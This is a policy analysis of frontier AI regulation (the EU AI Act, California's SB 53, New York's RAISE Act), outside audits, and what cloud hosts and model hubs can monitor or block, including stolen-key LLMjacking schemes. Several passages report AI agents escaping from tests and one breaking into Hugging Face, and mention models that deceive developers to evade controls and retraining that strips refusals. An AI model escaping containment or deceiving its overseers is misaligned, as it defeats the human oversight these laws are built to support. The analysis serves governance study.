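The gaps in compensation law leave victims unpaid and also make carelessness cheaper for developers.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when lawsuits are enough and when governments also need rules made in advance. Rules work better if companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or if victims would often fail to sue. Lawsuits work better if companies understand the risks better than officials do, and they also cost less to run because courts deal only with cases where harm occurs.

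The first two conditions are common with powerful AI models. A disaster could cost more than the developer can pay, as in the invented example, and a cardholder may never find out which break-in exposed the card. Money also cannot bring back someone who has died. But developers know far more about their models than officials do, so lawmakers have hesitated to write detailed safety rules. Instead, the laws in the European Union, California and New York mostly require the largest developers to write their own safety plans, disclose parts of them and report serious incidents.

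A duty like this protects everyone, so it may not be owed to anyone in particular. How much it helps the owner of a hacked website depends on whether the owner can find out that the developer broke it and can then enforce it.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
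| Who is covered | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, under the same thresholds as in California |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | Similar to California's |
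| First incident report | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### Systemic risk in the EU

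The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers therefore owe the duty to society and answer for it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

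The threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate of a model's total is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in its training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold. With twice as much text, the model would be above it.

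The threshold measures how much training went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments wanted the threshold updated because tens of models would soon pass it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of July 27, still has the old figure. The Commission can change the figure and can also classify a less heavily trained model as a systemic risk if its abilities justify that. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from Article 55.

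Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces the duties, which take up only a few lines. Most large developers rely on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) for the details, though signing it is voluntary. A developer that signs promises to identify its model's systemic risks, analyze each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess it. The developer must also have its safety framework in place at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

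The developer proposes its own standard for acceptable risk and must justify it to the AI Office. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that this much discretion, together with the industry's part in writing standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents. Letting developers propose the standard does use what they know, and a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date. But this approach works only if the AI Office has enough expertise to recognize a standard that is too lax.

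### Reporting incidents to Brussels

Under the Code, a developer has 2 days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or to property. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so a developer that monitors its models poorly might report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. To prevent this, the Code requires developers to look for incidents in places such as police reports and the news.

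OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would belong in the five-day category. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents in which their agents escaped from tests. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. On November 6, the AI Office had to ask both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, so it does not yet have a reliable reporting system.

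Since August, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, test a model itself, order safeguards, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. It describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps the stronger powers for cases where talking is not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor the industry, a small team given that companies can spend far more on preparing their answers.

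### Who can complain about a breach?

The owner of a hacked website would have trouble learning whether the developer had broken Article 55, because incident reports go to the authorities. Developers that sign the Code publish summaries of their frameworks and risk assessments only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave commercially sensitive details out of these summaries.

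Even if the owner found out, they could not report it through the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*. The tool accepts individuals' complaints about certain AI systems but excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain developers' duties for their models. Someone could use it to complain about a chatbot that fails to disclose that it is an AI, but not about a developer that skipped its risk assessment for the model behind the chatbot.

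Businesses that build products on a model can complain through a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that these businesses have to give their names and that the developer they depend on can read the file when it defends itself, so they may be reluctant to complain. Developers' employees and others who work with them can report anonymously through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

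Outsiders still have two indirect routes. The Code requires developers to tell third parties how to report a serious incident, so the website's owner could send evidence to the developer or the AI Office. The EU's rules on representative actions also cover the AI Act, so approved consumer groups can ask a court to stop a violation that harms consumers collectively. It is less certain whether such a group could sue on behalf of people who never dealt with the developer, and a hacked business does not count as a consumer.

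### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The vetoed bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) instead requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow the practices they describe. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

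According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law covers any company that "trained or initiated the training" of a large enough model. Some duties therefore apply before a release. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which partly addresses the danger from models that customers never see.

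The duties cover only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must cause the harm by helping to create weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The $5,000 hacking campaign would fall far below these thresholds.

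Even the Hugging Face break-in might not have to be reported under SB 53. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's Code is better suited to prevention because it covers serious breaches in which nobody was hurt, and developers and regulators can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster, with much less harm to the public.

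The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have reached up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The March 2026 amendments removed the ban, lowered the fines and brought most of the text into line with California's law. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee the developers.

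As a result, neither state prohibits developers from releasing a dangerous model. But a developer can break the law by releasing one if its framework promised to hold such a model back. This gives developers a reason to make only vague promises, which are harder to violate.

The fines may also be too small to deter developers. In the invented example, delaying the release cost the company's owners $5 million. If a law had required the delay, neither a $1 million fine nor a $3 million one would have changed their decision, even if they were certain to be caught. The EU's €15 million fine would have, if they thought they had at least about a one in three chance of paying it. However, a state could fine a company for several violations, and the damage to its reputation from a prosecution could cost it more than the fine.

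### Could the public enforce these laws?

Members of the public can read the published frameworks, and in California they can report a critical incident to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so the public cannot see them. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not name the companies. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and New York's act likewise gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation. A Californian who had lost money might try to sue over a breach of SB 53 under the state's unfair competition law, but a court could refuse to allow the claim.

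Employees are more likely than outsiders to notice that a company is ignoring its own framework. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employer about dangers from catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The protection covers staff whose job is to deal with critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices the same problem might have to rely on other laws.

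American environmental law gives the public a larger role. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, factories and sewage plants that discharge into rivers must measure their pollution and file reports that anyone can read. If the reports show a violation, affected people can give 60 days' notice and then sue to make the polluter comply. Any fines go to the government, so the suits serve to stop the pollution rather than to compensate the people who bring them.

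Public reporting and enforcement through lawsuits would be harder for AI than for pollution. A pollution permit contains numerical limits, while a judge would have to interpret an AI developer's promise to keep risks acceptable. Full incident reports could teach attackers how to get around safeguards, and competitors might sue to slow each other down. These are good reasons to delay or edit the reports and to limit who can sue, but they do not justify hiding the name of every company that has had an incident, or preventing a hacked business from asking a court to enforce a safeguard that the developer promised.

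### How much do developers disclose?

Before most of these rules took effect, the largest developers were telling the public less than they had a year earlier. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their data, models and effects on the world. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta ranked in the middle.

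Part of the fall comes from changes to the study. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and added new companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Six companies, including Anthropic, did not submit reports, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. But some companies had stopped publishing facts they used to disclose. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and it is hard to attribute drops that large entirely to new questions.

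Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Information about use and effects is probably the most important for third parties, because it could show whether a model is hurting people. Most companies published safety tests, but often in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. Companies that signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher than the others, but this may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

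IBM's score shows that a developer can disclose much more and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies, whose purchasing departments ask for such information. Wan and colleagues do not expect market pressure to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is worst.

### Outside auditors and the White House accord

Some facts about a model should stay secret, such as the details of an unpatched weakness in its safeguards, but an auditor can examine them in confidence and publish a conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers face less rigorous outside scrutiny than food suppliers, makers of consumer products or companies filing financial accounts. Most outside assessments used only public information. When developers shared more, they did so under private contracts and could substantially influence the timing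 and scope of the assessment and what the assessors published.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best audits in use at the time, which rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend the second as the next goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A clean audit today is therefore useful but limited evidence, and it can become outdated within days if the developer changes the model.

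The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an organization that promotes AI auditing, and several co-authors belong to groups that assess models, so they stand to benefit from more audits. They acknowledge the idea's main weakness, which is that the company usually pays its auditor and may look for a lenient one. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want an independent body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies.

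The US government has chosen voluntary audits. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

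The accord could bring outside scrutiny to companies that have disclosed little sooner than a new statute would. But it gives the public no right to see the auditors' findings and no way to make a company keep its promise. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public commitment as a deceptive practice, depending on how precise the commitment was and whether the agency chose to act.

### Amodei's proposals

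In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

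David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic could gain this way because it already has large safety teams and could meet expensive requirements more easily than a new competitor. If it also helped write the tests, they might suit its methods.

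Other parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company trying to protect its lead. The waiting period would most burden the company with the strongest model, and a government that can block training could block Anthropic from training its own models. A revenue threshold like California's would spare small competitors most of the cost. Sacks's charge is a good reason to examine who writes the tests and who has to pass them, but a rule can benefit Anthropic and still protect the public.

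Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, raised a similar concern about Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September. Unlike Sacks, who objects to the regulation, she wants more of it and fears that companies are trying to preempt it. She asked how the embedded evaluators would be selected and whether a body run by the industry should make decisions that affect everyone. A public agency could choose and pay the evaluators and publish their main conclusions, which would address much of her objection. Amodei's main proposals give new powers to officials and evaluators, so people outside the companies would still depend on those officials and evaluators to act.

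Officials also need the staff to use such powers. Ramos notes that an executive order by President Trump asks frontier companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Checking a powerful model in that time would take a large expert staff, which Ramos thinks governments should start building now.

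## What can a cloud host see and stop?

Officials could also check a developer's claims with the cloud companies that rent it machines or sell access to its models. A cloud host can be held responsible only for what it can know and change, which depends on whether it rents out machines, runs the model itself or offers the files for download. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes all three arrangements. Microsoft processes the prompts when it runs the model, but the customer manages rented machines and decides where to run a downloaded copy.

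### Compute rental

A cloud host knows at least the name and payment details a customer gave. Its billing records show how many machines the customer used, for how long, and which chips they contained. The host may have little more than an email address and a card number for someone who rents one machine for an afternoon, but a customer renting 10,000 chips will have negotiated a contract with its sales staff.

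Hosts also measure how hard their chips are working and how much data passes between them, to find faults and plan capacity. These measurements give some idea of what a customer is doing. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data, while the load from a finished model usually rises and falls with its users' demand. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that hosts could probably tell the two apart at large scale, using data they mostly already have. A customer might disguise a training run, and the paper lists such evasion among the problems still to solve.

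A cloud host can also record which addresses a rented machine contacts, when, and how much data it sends, although encryption usually hides the contents. A machine that tries to log in to a thousand online shops in a week may be attacking them, or a security firm may be using it to test its clients' websites. The host may not learn which until a website owner complains.

Even then, the host may see only part of an attack. A hacker can run an agent's software on a machine rented from one company and send the agent's prompts to a model hosted by another. Only the first company then carries the attack traffic, but it can't read the encrypted prompts and replies that the second company processes.

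A host that only rents out machines doesn't see the customer's code or data, so it can't tell what text a model learned from, whether the developer ran a particular safety test, or what people ask the finished model to do. The host owns the hardware and might find a way to read its memory, but businesses rent machines on the understanding that nobody will, and the large cloud companies design their systems to keep their own staff out.

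### Estimating the size of a training run

Hosts can still estimate how many arithmetic operations a customer's work required, which is called compute accounting. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their maximum. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is:

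10⁴ chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is twice the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk and about a fifth of the threshold in California and New York. The host can take the number of chips and days from the bill. The 40% is less certain, but even at 20% the total would be just above the EU's threshold. If the customer had told regulators that it wasn't training any large models, the host's records would give them a good reason to ask questions.

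The total does not show whether the customer trained one large model or ten smaller ones. Heim and colleagues suggest that the developer explain what it did and that the host check the explanation against its usage records. A developer could also divide the work among several hosts. If it trained the model for 20 days with each of three hosts, moving the unfinished model each time, each host would count about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Regulators would have to combine the three records to see that the model exceeded it, which is why Heim and colleagues want hosts to keep their records in a standard form. They would also apply the rules to companies that train models in their own data centers, where there is no outside host to ask.

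A cloud host can learn little about harmful use of a finished model from compute accounting. By a common estimate, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10²⁰ operations to process a billion tokens, or one hundred-thousandth of the training run in the example. A hacker could use those tokens to attack many websites, and the host would record the same total as if a law firm had used them to summarize contracts. The few minutes of retraining that can remove a model's refusals wouldn't stand out in these records either.

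### Four roles for a host

Heim and colleagues compare cloud hosts with banks and airlines, which governments already require to check their customers and turn some of them away. They argue that hosts should take on four roles, and they assessed how far each was technically feasible in 2024:

| Role | What the host would do | What was feasible in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft and sabotage | Protection against opportunistic attackers, but not against persistent, well-funded experts |
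| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and the computing they use | Highly feasible, and hosts already kept many such records |
| Verifier | Check who customers are and whether they describe their work truthfully | Identity checks and estimates of large workloads were likely feasible; checks on code or training data were not, unless the host could read them |
| Enforcer | Restrict or cut off customers who break the rules | Closing an account was easy; blocking one particular model was not, unless the host could read the customer's code or data |

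The proposal covers customers who rent enough machines to train or run the most advanced models. It leaves out services that offer ready-made models and the many small customers whose computing use is unremarkable. Under the proposal, the hacker in the $5,000 campaign would probably have been too small a customer to attract attention.

Hosts may help the owner of a hacked website most by keeping records. If investigators trace an attack to a rented machine, the host's records can link the machine to a person or a payment, though a careful criminal will have given false details. The records also help after an accident, when investigators need to know whose model was running. Hosts can collect these records without reading anyone's prompts.

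Enforcement is cruder, because closing a deployer's account to stop one hacker who uses its product also cuts off all the honest users. Heim and colleagues mention milder steps, such as slowing a customer's work or reducing the number of machines available until the customer has answered questions. These steps make sense for a training run that lasts weeks, but they may come too late to stop a break-in that takes a day.

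Later research has made some progress on verification through confidential computing. The hardware encrypts the customer's work while it runs, so that even the host cannot read it, and produces a signed record of which software ran. In principle, a developer could use this record to prove that it had tested a model without revealing the model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model in such a protected environment. The auditor did not need to see the model's weights, and the developer did not need to see the test questions. Proving what data thousands of chips used to train a new model would be much harder.

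Confidential computing can also leave a host knowing less than before. If a customer encrypts everything and offers no proof about its workload, the host can see only the bill, the load on the machines and the network traffic. The technique therefore helps the public only if somebody can require the customer to provide such proof.

### Managed model services

The host of a managed model service usually has much better information, because its own systems process each prompt and answer. It can screen them for dangerous content before the user gets a reply, store them for later analysis, or let its employees read them. Whether it does so is mostly a matter of policy, and the policies changed considerably in 2026. In June, AWS said its checks on Bedrock were automated, with no human review and no storage of prompts or answers. By November, it was storing prompts and answers for the most capable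 models.

The rules now differ by host and by model, as the documents of AWS, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* and Microsoft show:

| Host and models | What the host stores for abuse checks | Can its staff read it? | Who can avoid this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Yes, if automated checks flag it | Eligible customers, until December 31, 2026 |
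| Amazon: most OpenAI models | Flagged prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | The policy mentions only automated checks | Eligible customers who ask |
| Google: most of its own models | Flagged prompts, for up to 90 days | Yes | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, by default |
| Google: the most capable Claude and OpenAI models | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Yes, if automated checks flag it | Projects that the developer approves, for some models |
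| Microsoft: OpenAI's models and others it sells directly | A sample of prompts and answers from suspicious use; no period given | Yes | Customers whom Microsoft approves |

Microsoft uses filters to screen each prompt and answer as the model runs, and other software to look for signs of repeated abuse. If that software finds any, an AI model may review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers, and employees may then review them too. Microsoft does not state how long it stores this material, but an employee answering a question on the company's forum put the limit at 30 days (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

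Customers who want to avoid storage and human review need Microsoft's approval. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers who have an account team or belong to an eligible program. It may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. The automated checks can continue after approval. If they detect severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again.

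Storing requests matters because a single request can look harmless. An attacker might ask a model to explain an error message, then use another account to ask for a script that tests passwords. A system that checks each request and immediately deletes it could miss the connection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) gives this as the reason for keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic also found that stolen customer accounts were hard to detect without monitoring how people normally used them.

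The developer can decide how closely its hosts monitor customers. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, the 30-day rule applies to Fable and Mythos on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, with temporary exemptions for some businesses. The hosts apply the rule differently. Google requires customers of Fable 5 to share their stored prompts and answers with Anthropic, while Amazon stores its customers' prompts and answers without sharing them. If an attacker used both services, evidence of the attack could be split between them, and Anthropic would receive only the part stored by Google.

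Microsoft has a different arrangement for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Anthropic operates the service itself, either on Microsoft's machines or on its own. Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's machines. Even on Microsoft's machines, Anthropic's safety systems flag suspicious content, and Anthropic reviews it. So although Microsoft bills the customer, Anthropic is in a better position to notice an attack.

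### Exemptions and the customer's own logs

Many customers who are exempt from having their prompts logged for abuse checks have good reasons to want the exemption. A bank or a law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will read their documents. But the exemption removes evidence that the host could use to detect an attack. For most of its own models, Google exempts customers with a Master Agreement, typically larger companies, whether or not they handle anything confidential.

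Anthropic worked with more than 100 businesses to design its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program as a compromise. Each customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the records for signs of hacking, stolen passwords or work on biological weapons. They send any warning to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees do not have to read the records.

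This should work well against thieves, because the customer wants to catch them. It is weaker against a dishonest customer, who would receive the warning about its own conduct. Most of the businesses Anthropic names are large and regulated, so few are likely to be criminal fronts. But one of their employees might misuse the model and also be able to influence the investigation. Anthropic could reduce this risk by requiring customers to report serious warnings to it or to an independent reviewer.

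Google has a similar policy for a version of Gemini 4 Argon labeled "Cyber Permissive". It stores the logs in the customer's own environment for up to 30 days and waives human review for customers with a Master Agreement, though automated checks still apply. Judging by its name, this version probably refuses fewer requests about hacking, so it is odd that it gets less human oversight.

### What a managed service can stop

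The host of a managed service can block a single answer, suspend a customer or withdraw a model. During the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users, according to InfoQ (2026), and other Claude models kept working on Bedrock. A host that only rents out machines could not easily have withdrawn specific models, because it may not know which customers are running them.

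Suspending a suspicious customer usually takes longer. AWS may first email the address on the account to ask what the customer is doing, and can suspend access if nobody replies. Google's employees may also ask for an explanation. Asking first protects honest customers from losing a service because of a false alarm. But an attacker as fast as the one in the $5,000 campaign could finish a break-in while the host waits for a reply. During that time, a host could block the most dangerous requests and leave the rest of the account open.

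Even a host that reads every prompt may be unable to tell whether a request is legitimate. In the earlier example, nothing in the prompt would show AWS that the user was lying about owning the website.

### Model hubs

A model hub can scan an uploaded model's files for malicious code, read its description, test it and remove it. It can also require people to log in before downloading a model. The hub then knows which accounts downloaded it, but little about what their owners intend to do with it. Some checks are less thorough than customers might assume. Microsoft, for example, warns that it does not scan every model in its catalog for flaws that could leak data.

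Removing a file from a hub stops new downloads there, but people who already have copies can run them without connecting to the hub, and can also alter them and upload them elsewhere. If the hub also runs the model on its own machines, it can read the prompts and shut that service down.

In May 2025, the model hub Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, which some users had used to make sexual images of people without their consent. In July, 404 Media reported that users had uploaded about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hubs can block exact copies of a banned file by comparing digital fingerprints, but even a tiny change to the file changes its fingerprint.

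Removal can still prevent some harm. A person who would have clicked on a popular model may not bother to search for a copy elsewhere, and a hub that acts within an hour leaves fewer copies than one that waits a month. But the hub has the most control before it makes the files public, so checks at upload are more useful than removal later.

### When the customer is a victim too

Lawmakers have considered requiring hosts to verify their customers' identities. Such a check can confirm who opened an account, but not who is using it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2, 2026) described criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and use AI models at the companies' expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that the attacks affected banks and other financial companies, retailers, technology firms and transportation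 companies.

One group of criminals often steals access to AI models and another resells it. A service called Jet Night charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers think only stolen access could make this profitable. One of Jet Night's suppliers used stolen keys, the secret codes that let software use a paid service, to send more than 500,000 requests to AI models in less than eight hours. This left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

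The victim was a real organization, so it would have passed any identity check. The host would have had an accurate record of the customer but would not have known who was sending the requests. Jet Night's subscribers could use the models without passing the host's checks. Stolen keys can also give outsiders access to a gated release. If the keys' owner is exempt from having its prompts stored, the thief's prompts may not be stored either.

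Identity checks should work better against resellers who open their own accounts. The Hacker News reported in August that researchers at the login company Okta had found a service called Poison Claude with 872 active users. It advertised that it pooled accounts opened with free credits, such as the $100 that AWS gave new Bedrock customers, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. Requiring a different verified person for each new account would make collecting those credits slower and more expensive. It would reduce this trade but not end it, because criminals could still use stolen identities or pay people to open accounts.

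Rented computing power can also be stolen. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese summary of an earlier Google report, describes an intruder who entered a company's Google Cloud account with an access code a developer had accidentally exposed on GitHub. The intruder turned on Google's AI services, requested a larger allowance of Nvidia chips and ran several large machines at the company's expense. Google's billing records would have listed all of this as the company's own use.

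The host has a better chance of catching a thief by watching how the account behaves. In several of the cases Google investigated, the victims' AI services were off until the intruders turned them on. Without reading any prompts, the host can easily spot an account that has never used AI and suddenly makes 17 calls a second. But one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' security alerts, and a thief who kept to the customer's normal pattern of use might go unnoticed for weeks.

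A spending limit would reduce the damage even if nobody noticed the theft. The thief in the Jet Night case averaged about $2,000 a minute, so a limit of $10,000 a day would have stopped the calls after about five minutes. The same limit could cut off a hospital or a shop on an unusually busy day. A host could avoid this by letting customers set their own limits and requiring a second person at the company to approve any increase, so that a thief with one stolen key couldn't raise the limit.

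## What does the law ask of cloud hosts and model hubs?

A cloud host could verify its customers, keep records of large training runs and watch for stolen accounts, but few laws require it to. The United States has proposed such duties several times and imposed them mainly to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. The European Union has general rules for companies that store other people's material, but it wrote them before hosts commonly ran models that produce new material. Where no specific duty applies, a victim has to persuade a court that the host wrongly helped the attacker.

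### The American proposal to check foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud hosts to verify the identities of their foreign customers and keep records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explained that foreign hackers were renting American machines, attacking from them and quickly moving to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were. American hosts had no common practice for identifying customers.

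Under the proposal, each host would have written its own procedure for verifying foreign customers and made its foreign resellers verify their own customers. The commerce secretary could have exempted hosts that already had good defenses against abuse. The secretary could also have ordered hosts to restrict accounts linked to a person or country with a record of hacking from American machines.

Hosts would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training a large model that could help with hacking. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a host would have had to report such a transaction only if it had "knowledge" of it. Knowledge included being aware that the transaction was highly probable, so a host could not have avoided reporting by deliberately ignoring an obvious training run.

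The identity checks could have helped the owner of a hacked website trace whoever rented the attacking machine, although ITIF doubted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the checks would stop skilled attackers who use valid accounts. The training reports would have done little for that owner, because they covered the training of new models and the hacker in the $5,000 campaign used finished ones.

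The proposal has not taken effect. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) showed no final rule in February 2026. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the training reports and the checks by resellers. The main identity checks rest on an order from his first term, so the department could still return to that part.

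### California's computing-cluster duties

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by covering American customers as well as foreign ones. According to the California Legislature's digest, the duties would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". In the final bill, this generally meant a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train.

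The company operating the machines would have had to record such a customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's work promptly, a duty described in a California State Assembly analysis.

Few customers would have met the threshold. The customer in the earlier example, who rented 10,000 chips for 60 days, would have needed 50,000 chips to reach it. A hacker who rented one machine would have remained as anonymous as before.

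In his veto message, Newsom mainly criticized the bill for regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the duties for companies that rent out machines. California therefore requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks but doesn't require cloud hosts to check whether an unknown customer is training a comparable model.

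### Export controls on rented chips

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but for years those companies could rent the same chips in another country because the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, treated cloud computing as a service, not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to change this, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let the bureau control remote access to American technology when its use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

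The bill has not become law. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders agreed in December to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defense bill, but not the cloud bill.

The bureau went ahead without it and issued a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips abroad if it knows they will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

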